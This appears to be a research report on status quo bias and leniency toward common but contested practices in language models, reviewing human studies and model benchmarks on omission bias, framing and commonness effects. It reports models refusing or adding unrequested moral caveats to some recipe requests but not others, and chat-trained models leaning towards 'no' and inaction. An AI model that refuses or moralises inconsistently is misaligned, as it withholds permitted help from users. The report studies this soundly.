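# Measuring status quo bias in how language models judge widespread but contested practices

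## The question and the terms it needs

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour a state of affairs more than the reasons for it justify, because it already exists. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1980s, and researchers now look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *CogBias* (2026) is one recent attempt to measure it in these models. A moral version of the bias would concern widespread practices that informed people still argue about, such as eating factory-farmed meat, buying clothes from factories with poor labour conditions, or flying often. A biased model would pass over these without comment but treat rarer practices of similar moral weight as needing justification.

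Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to braise a pork shoulder, and it gives an oven temperature and a time. The user then asks how to braise a dog shoulder, and the chatbot either declines or puts a paragraph on the ethics of eating dogs before the recipe. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this split in an older generation of models, which mostly complied with prompts about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens but refused about 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

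The split is a reason to look harder, but there are innocent explanations for it. One is that the law differs. Since 2018 a US federal statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, has forbidden anyone to knowingly slaughter a dog or cat for human consumption, or to buy, sell, ship or possess one for that purpose, with a fine of up to $5,000. The ban covers only conduct that affects interstate or foreign commerce or takes place under special federal jurisdiction, and it exempts Native American religious ceremonies. Still, a model that warns an American cook about the ban gives true and useful information, and no such federal ban exists for pork. Another explanation is that pork comes from an inspected trade, while a dog carcass in the United States may be someone's pet.

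A model's single answer about pork and its single answer about dog meat could also differ by chance, because incidental details can affect its judgement. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding emotionally charged but irrelevant pictures and stories to existing moral tests sometimes shifted models' judgements by 30% or more, even where the right answer was obvious.

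In a convincing demonstration, the user would say that she lives where both meats are legal and that she bought both from a licensed butcher. The researcher would make the request in twenty wordings, several times each. The model would keep expressing the reservation about the dog but not the pig, and would give a reason that applies to both animals, such as their capacity to suffer. Law, supply and chance would then explain little of the difference. The remaining explanations would be a real moral difference between pigs and dogs or the fact that eating pigs is normal.

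Matching answers don't prove that a model is unbiased either. A chatbot trained never to comment on the ethics of food will give recipes for both dog and pork without objection, but it may still call eating dogs wrong and eating pigs acceptable when asked directly.

### Common, and in dispute

A contested practice is one that many people engage in and whose moral acceptability informed people dispute, with serious arguments on both sides. Brushing one's teeth doesn't qualify because, although it is very common, nobody has a moral case against it, so a model that never mentions its ethics isn't leaving anything out. Commercial surrogacy, in which would-be parents pay a woman to carry a pregnancy, doesn't qualify either, because very few people do it, even though philosophers and legislators seriously dispute it. It could still serve as the rare practice in a comparison with a common one.

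Disapproval alone doesn't make a practice contested. Many teachers once forced left-handed children to write with their right hand, but they had no serious moral argument against writing with the left. Researchers will judge differently what counts as a serious argument, so they have good reason to write down their criterion before they collect any answers.

How common a practice is depends on the place and the time. Ko (2026), in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*, reports that South Korea had 1,537 registered dog meat farms when its government announced a ban on the trade in February 2024. By 21 September 2026 only 198 were operating, and the ban takes effect on 7 February 2027. Teo (2026), in *South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’*, talked to a woman who has run a dog stew shop in Seoul for 45 years. Dogs have become companions in South Korea,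 and her business has shrunk to a third of what it was. Dog stew is an old dish in her shop, though a request for it would sound bizarre in Ohio. Anyone who calls a practice "common" in a test therefore has to say among whom and when.

### What people do and what people approve of

People easily confuse what is common with what is accepted, and psychologists use two terms to distinguish them. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of.

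Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, describe an experiment that separated the two norms. People in a littered area saw someone, secretly working with the experimenters, drop litter. They were more likely to drop their own where the old litter lay scattered than where somebody had swept it into a pile. Both scenes showed that many people litter, but the pile also showed that somebody disapproved. The two norms can also conflict. In a United States forest where signs forbade taking petrified wood, visitors stole more of it when another sign told them how many earlier visitors had done so. Households that learned they used less energy than their neighbours began to use more, an effect that disappeared when researchers added a smiling or sad face to signal approval or disapproval.

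Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment shows how to vary one norm while leaving out the other. About 1,200 online players each had a dollar to divide with a stranger. Some first read that most players give at least a set amount (20 or 50 cents), while others read a suggestion that they give at least that amount. The suggestion made players more likely to give that much, and the statement about most players had no apparent effect. The technique applies directly to language models, although giving a stranger a small sum is very different from judging factory farming. A researcher can tell a model how many people do something without saying what anyone thinks of it.

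Neither kind of norm determines whether a practice is right. Even if most people in a country eat factory-farmed meat and most see nothing wrong with it, the argument against it could be sound or unsound. The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse what is common with what is right. Heyes (2023) points out in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that scholars who define norms as shared "standards" leave it unclear whether a standard is a level of quality or merely what is common, and the everyday word "normal" has the same double sense.

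### How convention could get into a model

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to make these predictions on an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. In that writing, pork probably appears mainly in recipes, menus and shopping lists, with no moral comment, while dog meat, at least in English, probably appears mainly in stories about cruelty or foreign custom. A model that predicts such text well has learned this difference in tone, whether or not anyone intended it.

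Models do seem to pick up some moral content this way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that large-scale statistical learning can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision, and that English-heavy text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. But models may not simply absorb local custom. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' verdicts across languages and found that the patterns shifted with the language but only partly matched the values of its speakers.

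Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In preference training, people (or models that stand in for them) compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. These raters bring their own sense of what is ordinary. If most of them find a remark on animal suffering preachy under a pork recipe but sensible under a dog recipe, the training will reward the model for including it only with the dog recipe, even if nobody intended that. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that the text and the later training are both likely sources of what they found, but they acknowledge that they are speculating.

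Developers can also train models towards values they have chosen and written down. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses such a document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate synthetic training data, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*. The document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, discourages needless caveats and moralising at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. It also includes the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the values the model should weigh. These aims can conflict when the model writes a pork recipe. An even-handed ban on moralising would remove ethical comments from pork and dog recipes alike. But a caveat is more likely to look needless when the practice is familiar, so a rule against preaching could widen the gap between how the model treats common and rare practices, even while everyone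 involved believed they were applying the rule fairly.

Delphi, an earlier model, gave yes-or-no verdicts on moral statements. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) recounts that its developers trained it on a "commonsense norm bank" that combined five large datasets of short statements about everyday norms. Its verdicts were in effect estimates of injunctive norms, presented as answers about right and wrong.

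### The claim and what a test of it needs

The claim to be tested is that language models judge a common contested practice more mildly, or with fewer moral reservations, than a rare practice of similar moral weight, and that no good reason explains the difference. A model's "judgement" here means the verdict in the text it produces, whether or not the model has an inner opinion.

Researchers put such claims to models through prompts. A prompt is any text someone gives a model to respond to, such as a user's question. In one experiment, Jotautaitė and colleagues used the instruction "Please continue" followed by an unfinished phrase about eating a pig. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models. The same team built a benchmark called SpeciesismBench from 1,003 statements a user might make, including one from someone happy with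 their pigskin jacket. The model has to label each statement morally wrong or morally acceptable.

Free-form answers take more work because someone must decide whether, say, a sentence about slaughterhouses amounts to an objection. Jotautaitė and colleagues sorted 660 outputs by hand into five categories. Other researchers use a model judge, a second model that is given the answer and instructions for grading it. A model judge is fast and cheap, but it was trained on much the same kind of text as the model under test. If it has picked up the same assumptions about pork from that text, it may grade a recipe as complete even though the recipe leaves out how the pig lived.

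Any test for status quo bias needs a comparison, a measure and a baseline. The comparison is between a common practice and a rare one, or between two descriptions of the same practice that state different frequencies. SpeciesismBench can't supply the pork-and-dog comparison because it excludes cats and dogs, on the ground that they typically enjoy more protection. The measure turns answers into numbers. One candidate is the share of recipes with an unprompted caveat, meaning a moral reservation the user didn't ask for. The baseline is the pattern of answers against which deviations count as bias.

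The size of the measured bias depends on the baseline chosen. For example, if a model adds a moral caveat to 5 of 100 pork recipes and 65 of 100 dog recipes, the gap is 60 percentage points. If an unbiased model would treat the two meats alike, the whole gap is bias. If reasons specific to dogs would justify a caveat in 25 more recipes out of 100, the bias is 60 − 25 = 35 points. People who agree on the size of the bias may still want opposite fixes. Someone who thinks factory farming is a grave wrong will want many more caveats on the pork recipes, while someone who thinks eating meat is harmless will want fewer on the dog recipes.

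The answer matters because many people now take advice from a small number of models. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion active users by OpenAI's count, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Practical advice has become the largest category of requests to it, at 28.1%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Requests for advice about meals, clothes and holidays can involve contested practices even when the user hasn't raised a moral question. Cookbook writers mostly leave out the pig's life too, but there are thousands of them and they don't all share the same habits. Askell and Carlsmith warn that a model that nudges its many users towards its own views could affect society far more than any one person doing the same. They offer this as a reason for restraint, which is an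 argument against adding a sermon to the pork recipe. It is also an argument against silence if users take silence to mean that there is nothing to discuss, though the usage figures don't show whether they do.

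## Favouring the existing state and favouring inaction

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) first demonstrated status quo bias experimentally in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students, mostly in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. The students chose the status quo more often than their preferences among the options could explain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser defined the status quo as doing nothing or keeping to a current or earlier decision.

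One question concerned an inheritance from a great-uncle. In the neutral version, the student received cash and could invest it in shares of a moderate-risk company, shares of a high-risk company, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. In the other versions, the uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the four, and the student had to decide whether to leave it there. Switching would cost very little in tax and fees, so avoiding those costs was no reason to keep the existing investment.

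When the uncle had already bought municipal bonds, 47% of the students kept them. In the neutral version 32% chose them, and when the uncle had bought something else only 21% did. The groups were small (the 47% stands for 9 students out of 19), but the same ordering appeared in 46 of 66 such comparisons across the questionnaire. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two equations to the pooled answers:

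- share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in neutral wording
- share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in neutral wording

If half of people would pick an option in neutral wording, about 59% pick it when it is the status quo and about 41% when the only alternative is the status quo. Support for an option that 10% would pick in neutral wording rises to about 25% when it is the status quo, so unpopular options gain the most.

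The result has mostly held up. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original scenarios with two groups of about 310 Americans each. They found the bias in three, including the investment question, but not in the fourth, about choosing a car's colour.

In the inheritance question, though, keeping the bonds also means doing nothing. A student who keeps them may be attached to the existing portfolio or may just dislike making a move. Another of the original questions avoids this overlap. Students acted as a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers, and they knew how much the previous commissioner had allotted to the town in an earlier drought. They had to name a figure, so they couldn't do nothing. They still gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the predecessor had given 100,000, and 200,000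 when the predecessor had given 300,000. Some of them may have reasonably treated the old figure as evidence of what the town needed, which would not be a bias.

### When keeping things as they are takes effort

Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action that persists even when a scenario is reworded so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome. It usually favours the same option as status quo bias, because most things stay as they are if nobody acts. In 1992, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated the two in experiments describing situations in which a change would happen unless someone acted to prevent it. Status quo bias would lead a person to act in these situations, while omission bias would lead them not to. Participants tended to prefer inaction even when it led to change.

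The same method works on a language model. Suppose a school canteen serves factory-farmed chicken, and a parent asks the model whether to write to the school about it. In one version, the chicken will stay on the menu unless a parent objects. In the other, the school will drop it next month unless a parent asks to keep it. A model with status quo bias would advise the parent not to write in the first version and to write in the second, because that keeps the chicken on the menu in both. A model with omission bias would advise against writing in both versions.

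### Why neither is quite the bias at issue

The advice doesn't show whether the model judges serving the chicken acceptable. Status quo bias and omission bias affect which option a model recommends. Leniency towards common practices affects its moral verdict on what people are doing, and either verdict can accompany either recommendation. The table gives an invented answer for each combination of verdict and recommendation.

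| | Advises the parent not to write | Advises the parent to write |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls the chicken acceptable** | "It's an ordinary lunch, so there's nothing to raise." | "It's an ordinary lunch, but the school should know that some families want another option." |
| **Calls the chicken wrong** | "The birds suffer badly, but one letter won't change the supplier." | "The birds suffer badly, and schools do listen to parents." |

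The model in the bottom left condemns a common practice but advises doing nothing, while the one in the top right excuses the practice but recommends action. A researcher who recorded only the advice would wrongly count the first as favouring the practice and the second as opposing it. The verdict alone isn't enough either, because a model in the top row shows bias only if it would object to a rarer food that raised the same concerns.

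A practice can also be the status quo without being common. In a family that has been vegetarian for three generations, a meatless dinner is the status quo, even though most of the neighbours eat meat.

Omission bias can still mislead a researcher who is testing for leniency towards common practices. Suppose one user asks "Should I give up pork?", another asks "Should I start eating dog?", and the model answers no to both. The model appears to favour the common meat, because the first user goes on eating pork and the second never eats dog. But a model that advises everyone against changing anything would give the same two answers, however it judged either meat. The researcher can avoid this problem by giving both users the same starting point, for example by having each already eat the meat in question.

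Conformity, which means moving towards an opinion that other people have stated, resembles the bias at issue. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Bito, Nishimoto and others gave six models a private preference for one fruit to display in a room and told them that their colleagues preferred another. Five of the six followed their colleagues more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in later evaluations. A model can excuse eating pork when the prompt mentions no colleagues, so leniency towards common practices doesn't require conformity in this sense.

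The other tendency is stability of values. Lee, Lee and Cho (2026), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, assigned models many characters to play and found that the models' answers kept leaning the same way, especially on avoiding harm and on fairness. They call this inertia, but it is the persistence of the model's own values, which might be lenient or severe towards any given common practice.

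### Inaction in models' moral advice

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in three studies and looked for the source of the differences in a fourth. The first study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2023 or 2024.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first study, in which these models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or expose unethical practices at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether a household should save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. This held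 whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the other nine, the models were more altruistic than people.

In the second study, with 474 participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again preferred inaction, and most also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, including one about helping a roommate. The models showed both tendencies there too, while according to Dolan the people showed neither. The researchers preregistered the second and third studies, which makes it less likely that they chose which results to report after seeing them.

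404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, a gap of about 49 percentage points.

These figures fit models that are both more altruistic than people and more reluctant to act. A preference for inaction alone would push the altruistic share as far below half in one version as above half in the other, so the two would average half. The models' average is about 75%, compared with about 50% for people.

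These results also fit a preference for the existing state, at least for some of the questions. In one example, a person hates a job that helps many people and wonders whether to quit. Staying in the job is both the inaction and the status quo. The same overlap occurs in another result that Dolan describes, in which models leaned towards leaving the law alone when asked about legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

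The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that was only pretrained, one further trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong preferences for inaction and for "no". This is evidence that models don't simply copy the two preferences from human writing, since the pretrained version had learned from that writing too. But the evidence comes from a single family of models. Chat training also changes many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

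Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a chatbot's answers are not enough to detect such biases. A rater in preference training sees answers to only one prompt at a time, and "stay in the job" may look like sensible advice. The rater never learns that the model would have given the opposite advice if the user had worded the question differently.

### One decision in two frames

These studies used few dilemmas, most of which set good consequences against moral rules. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, an earlier collection. They had a model rewrite each dilemma in two frames with the same two possible outcomes.

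In one dilemma, the reader has hit a deer with a car, and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend is waiting for permission, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the omission frame, the friend is about to go ahead, and the question is whether the reader will stop the friend. "No" means standing by in both frames, but the deer goes on suffering in the action frame and dies quickly in the omission frame. There are four possible pairs of answers.

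| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend? | Result | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | The deer lives on both times | Consistent |
| No | No | The model stands by both times | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | The model intervenes both times | Action bias |

The scores are simple proportions. If *n* is the number of scenarios in which both answers are readable, then:

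- omission bias rate = scenarios with two noes ÷ *n*
- action bias rate = scenarios with two yeses ÷ *n*
- consistent rate = scenarios with one of each ÷ *n*

The three rates add up to 1. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, answered no twice in 120 of 218 scenarios, yes twice in 2, and consistently in 96, which gives rates of 55%, 1% and 44%. A model that answered at random would score about 25%, 25% and 50%. An omission bias rate of 25% is therefore hard to interpret without the action bias rate.

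To select the 218 scenarios, Lee and colleagues had a model answer each pair of frames five times, reasoning each time from a different school of moral philosophy: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. They kept a scenario only if one school consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. Across eight models, the average omission bias rate was about 30% in the scenarios they kept and 12% in those they left out. The higher figure would be a poor estimate for moral questions in general, but it may be more accurate for contested practices, on which serious moral views also conflict.

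The eight models' rates ranged from about 6% to 55%. In each of three families, the larger model had the lower rate: 30% against 55% for Gemma 3, 11% against 49% for Llama 3.1, and 17% against 27% for Qwen3.5. GPT-4o mini's rate was 45%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but it intervened both times in 23% of scenarios, so it leaned towards action and still showed framing effects.

GPT-4o mini and the Llama models date from July 2024, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025, and Qwen3.5 from 2026. Most of them were well over a year old when the results appeared, and none is among the strongest models now in use. In a further test of five other models, the omission bias rates were 6% for GPT-4o, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for DeepSeek Chat and 25% for GLM-4.6. Grok 4.3 intervened both times in 15% of scenarios, more often than it stood by both times.

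Because "no" means inaction in both frames, a model that habitually answers "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found a strong bias towards "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the omission frame would help separate the two, because inaction would then be a "yes". A person could also answer "no" twice on principle. She might think it isn't her place to order the deer's death or to overrule a friend who has decided on it. Lee and colleagues accept that their rate doesn't imply that acting or standing by is morally better.

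Status quo bias wouldn't raise the omission bias rate. A model that always favoured the existing state would refuse to have the deer killed and would stop the friend from killing it, and that pair of answers counts as consistent. A model with a settled moral objection to killing the deer would give the same answers, so these scores can't distinguish a bias towards the existing state from a moral view.

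### What the prompting remedies did

Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions that might reduce omission bias. The table gives the average rates for the eight models.

| Instruction | Stands by both times | Intervenes both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
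| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Thinking step by step lowered omission bias in all eight models, by 16 points on average, but action bias rose by 8 points, so consistency improved by only 8. Llama 3.1 70B's consistency fell from 84% to 75%, because the share of scenarios in which it intervened both times rose from 5% to 17%. Stating a principle first helped six models but raised the small Llama model's omission bias rate from 49% to 90%.

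The instruction to imagine the reversed situation performed worst, although it comes closest to asking models to check their own consistency. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two unsuccessful instructions failed because they asked for a tentative answer first. A model that first favours inaction may then use its reasoning to defend that choice, whereas one that starts with a principle can apply it in both frames.

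Their own check of the step-by-step answers only partly supports this explanation. They looked at cases in which a model had stood by both times when answering directly. Language about principles or duties appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 45% of those that didn't change, which fits the explanation. But it also appeared in 62% of the cases in which the model overcorrected, switching to intervening both times.

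The shift towards action could distort a test of how models judge common practices. If a researcher adds "think step by step" to the prompt and the model starts advising users to give up pork, it may only have become more likely to recommend a change. The researcher would have to ask separately for its judgement of eating pork to find out whether that had changed too.

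## How being told that a practice is common changes moral judgement

The commonness effect is the change in a moral judgement when only the stated frequency of the practice changes. Suppose two groups read about a shopper who buys a shirt from a factory with poor labour conditions. One group reads that nine in ten people in her town buy such shirts, and the other reads that one in ten do. If the first group judges her more mildly, the gap between the groups' average ratings is the commonness effect. Because the shirt and the factory are the same in both versions, researchers don't have to decide whether two different practices are morally alike.

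### Experiments on people

Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments on how people's judgement of generous and selfish acts depends on how common those acts are, reported in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017). In such a game, each player receives some money and can keep it or invest any part of it for the whole group's benefit. After every round, the participants judged whether the players' choices were right or wrong and whether the players should lose some of their winnings.

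Participants thought better of generosity than of selfishness, but they judged either one as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players behaved that way. How common selfishness was also affected how willing they were to spend their own money on punishing selfish players, so the effect extended beyond ratings, which cost them nothing.

Some of this leniency may be reasonable. A player who gives while everyone else keeps their money gets exploited, which is an excuse for keeping one's own. The result on generosity is harder to justify. Participants rated generous acts as less moral when they were rare, although giving when nobody else does seems, if anything, more admirable.

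*Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms* (Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, 2015) is an earlier paper that tested more directly whether people link what is common with what is moral. Its first experiment used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two concepts share a response key. People who sort faster when "common" shares a key with "moral" associate the two, and the association was strong. In later experiments, participants inferred that common behaviour was approved and that approved behaviour was common. When recalling what they had read, they often confused statements about what people do with statements about what people ought to do. Being told how common a behaviour was also affected their own moral judgements, even when the information concerned another country.

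The largest of these projects suggests that people's own moral judgements are much harder to change than their beliefs about other people's judgements. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people. Participants read short scenarios about conventions (such as talking in a library), fairness (cheating on a test), harm (stealing a coworker's lunch) and personal preference (wearing socks with sandals). In the five main studies, they rated each behaviour on 100-point scales, answered ten trivia questions as a distraction, then reread the scenarios with a frequency added and rated everything again. Half of the participants read that 20% of the people in the scenario were doing it, and the other half read that 80% were.

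The table gives the average change from the first rating to the second across the five studies. The unit is the standardised difference, *d*, which is roughly the change divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants rated | Change after reading that 80% do it | Change after reading that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
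| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

These figures leave out the good behaviours, because their ratings were already close to the top of the scale. The 80% and 20% groups differed by 24 to 30 raw points in how much they revised their estimates of other people's approval, but by only 1 to 6 points in how much they revised their own moral judgement. The smaller gap was still statistically significant in every study, so commonness did affect people's own judgement, but only very slightly.

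Participants' own judgements changed by different amounts depending on the kind of behaviour, most for conventions and less for fairness. For harm and personal preference, participants became slightly harsher on the second reading whichever frequency they saw, and more so when they saw the 20% figure. Most objections to factory farming and sweatshops are about harm, so this result suggests a small effect for them. But people disagree about eating meat, whereas hardly anyone defends stealing a coworker's lunch, and someone who is unsure about a practice may be easier to influence than someone who is certain.

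Lindström and colleagues found clear changes in people's own judgements, but Deutchman and colleagues mostly did not. Two differences in design could explain this. The game in Lindström's study was new to the participants, so they had no settled opinion about it, while people already have views on cheating in tests. Deutchman's participants had also given a rating a few minutes earlier, and some may have repeated it to seem consistent.

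Prior knowledge also makes this experiment harder to run on meat eating. When participants read that a behaviour was common, their estimate of its approval rose less the more common they already believed it to be. Readers already know that eating meat is common, so telling them adds little, and they won't believe a claim that it's rare where they live. Setting the story in another country, as Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas did, partly avoids this problem.

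### Surveys show the same pattern but not its cause

Outside the laboratory, people who think a questionable act is common also tend to think it more justified. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021) analysed European Values Study answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries. Respondents had rated how frequent and how justified they thought eight questionable behaviours were, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex.

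The researchers calculated the association in two ways. They first checked, for each behaviour, whether the people who thought it more common also thought it more justified. They then checked whether each person was more lenient towards the behaviours that person thought more common. Both associations tended to be positive, and both were somewhat stronger among less religious people. The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that less religious people are less likely to take their moral views from religious authorities.

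Neither calculation shows that commonness causes leniency. A person who cheats on taxes may excuse it and assume that others do it too. In the comparison between behaviours, serious wrongs are probably rarer because people think them wrong. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a much stronger correlation with the same problem. Across 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, with ratings averaged over participants worldwide, perceived commonness and perceived appropriateness correlated at 0.84. The paper notes that norms may be influencing behaviour as well as the other way round.

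A model that treats common practices as acceptable may only be reproducing a correlation in its training text between how common a practice is and how acceptable people consider it. That correlation is probably mostly accurate, since people avoid many things because they're wrong. Only an experiment that changes the stated frequency of a practice and nothing else can show that frequency itself affects the model's judgement.

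### Why frequency might affect a judgement

The simplest explanation is that people treat a practice's frequency as evidence that others approve of it. If most people in an office leave at four, a newcomer can reasonably guess that the boss doesn't mind. The results of Deutchman and colleagues fit this explanation well, because participants changed their estimates of other people's approval far more than their own views.

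Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, work out what such a clue should be worth to an ideal reasoner. A traveller spends ten days in a city and sees a woman in sunglasses at the bus stop every day. If it's a different woman each time, sunglasses are probably usual there. If it's always the same woman, she may just like sunglasses. In their model the evidence that a behaviour is typical of the group, as opposed to a quirk of the people observed, is a likelihood ratio:

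likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [(1 − *ε*) × *β*/*α* + *ε*]^*T*

Here *T* is the number of different people seen doing it, *α* is the chance that a person does it if it's typical of the group, *β* is the lower chance if it isn't, and *ε* is the share of people who are exceptions. With illustrative values of 0.5 for *α*, 0.1 for *β* and 0.05 for *ε*, seeing one person do it gives odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of "typical", and seeing three different people do it gives about 72 to 1. Seeing the same person do it three times leaves the odds at about 4 to 1, because in the model, each person behaves consistently.

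A researcher writing prompts about how common a practice is needs to state how many people do it rather than how many times it is done. "Residents of this city take a million flights a year" could describe a city where nearly everyone flies or one where a small group flies very often, and only the first would be evidence of a norm.

Two other explanations don't depend on what anyone approves of. The psychologists Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian have argued that people tend to explain existing patterns by the supposed inherent features of the things involved. For example, someone may say that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlook history and marketing. If people give roses because roses suit the occasion, then giving them seems right. Someone who explains meat-eating by saying that human bodies need meat is reasoning in the same way, and may be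 overlooking subsidies, habit and price.

The last explanation is existence bias, a term from Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall, who proposed in 2009 that people treat the mere existence of something as a sign that it is good. In one of their studies, people found a galaxy shape more attractive when they read that it was more common. People don't approve or disapprove of galaxies, so the first explanation can't account for this result. But the study measured judgements of beauty, and moral judgements may work differently.

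People also openly cite normality as a reason. In 2015 Jared Piazza and colleagues asked people why it is acceptable to eat meat, and between 83% and 91% of the justifications were that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice. "Normal" was only one of these four reasons, and the answers don't show that normality caused anybody's opinion. A person may eat meat because it tastes good but say that everyone does it when asked to defend it.

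A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of whether being told that a practice is common changed its verdict. A model might mention that most people eat meat but give the same verdict it would have given anyway, or it might become more lenient after reading a frequency that it never mentions. Researchers can detect the second case only by comparing verdicts across prompts that state different frequencies.

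### A negligence experiment on models

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment by the law professor Christopher Jaeger. Jaeger wanted to know how ordinary people decide whether someone has been negligent, which in law means failing to take reasonable care. Economic theory suggests that they compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. They may instead look at what other people do.

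Jaeger's experiment had a 2×2 design, in which two features each take two values and every combination appears. The features were how many people take the precaution (90% or 10%) and whether it is cheap enough to be worth taking. To illustrate with an invented case, a shopkeeper doesn't salt the icy pavement outside her shop and a customer falls. The four versions would say:

| | Salting is cheap | Salting is expensive |
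|---|---|---|
| **90% of shopkeepers salt** | She skipped a cheap precaution that most take | She skipped an expensive precaution that most take |
| **10% of shopkeepers salt** | She skipped a cheap precaution that few take | She skipped an expensive precaution that few take |

Each participant read about four accidents, one for each combination of how common the precaution was and whether it was cheap, and said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were. Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point score, with higher scores meaning more blame. The average was 15.3 when 90% of people took the precaution and 10.3 when 10% did, a difference of about 5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 6.6). Making the precaution cheap raised the score by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance.

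In this report's terms, the practice being judged is skipping the precaution. When only 10% of people take the precaution, skipping it is the common choice, and people judge it more mildly.

Arbel gave the same four kinds of case to seven models from 2025 under two conditions. In one, the model answered as it normally would. In the other, it was told to answer from the perspective of one of 99 characters instead of its own. One character was Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat. Each model answered each kind of case 99 times in each condition, which produced 5,544 answers, of which 5,529 were usable.

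| | Effect of commonness | Effect of cost | Commonness ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Jaeger) | 5.0 points | 1.1 points (not significant) | 4.5 |
| Models, no character | 8.5 points | 6.8 points | 1.3 |
| Models playing characters | 9.7 points | 4.4 points | 2.2 |

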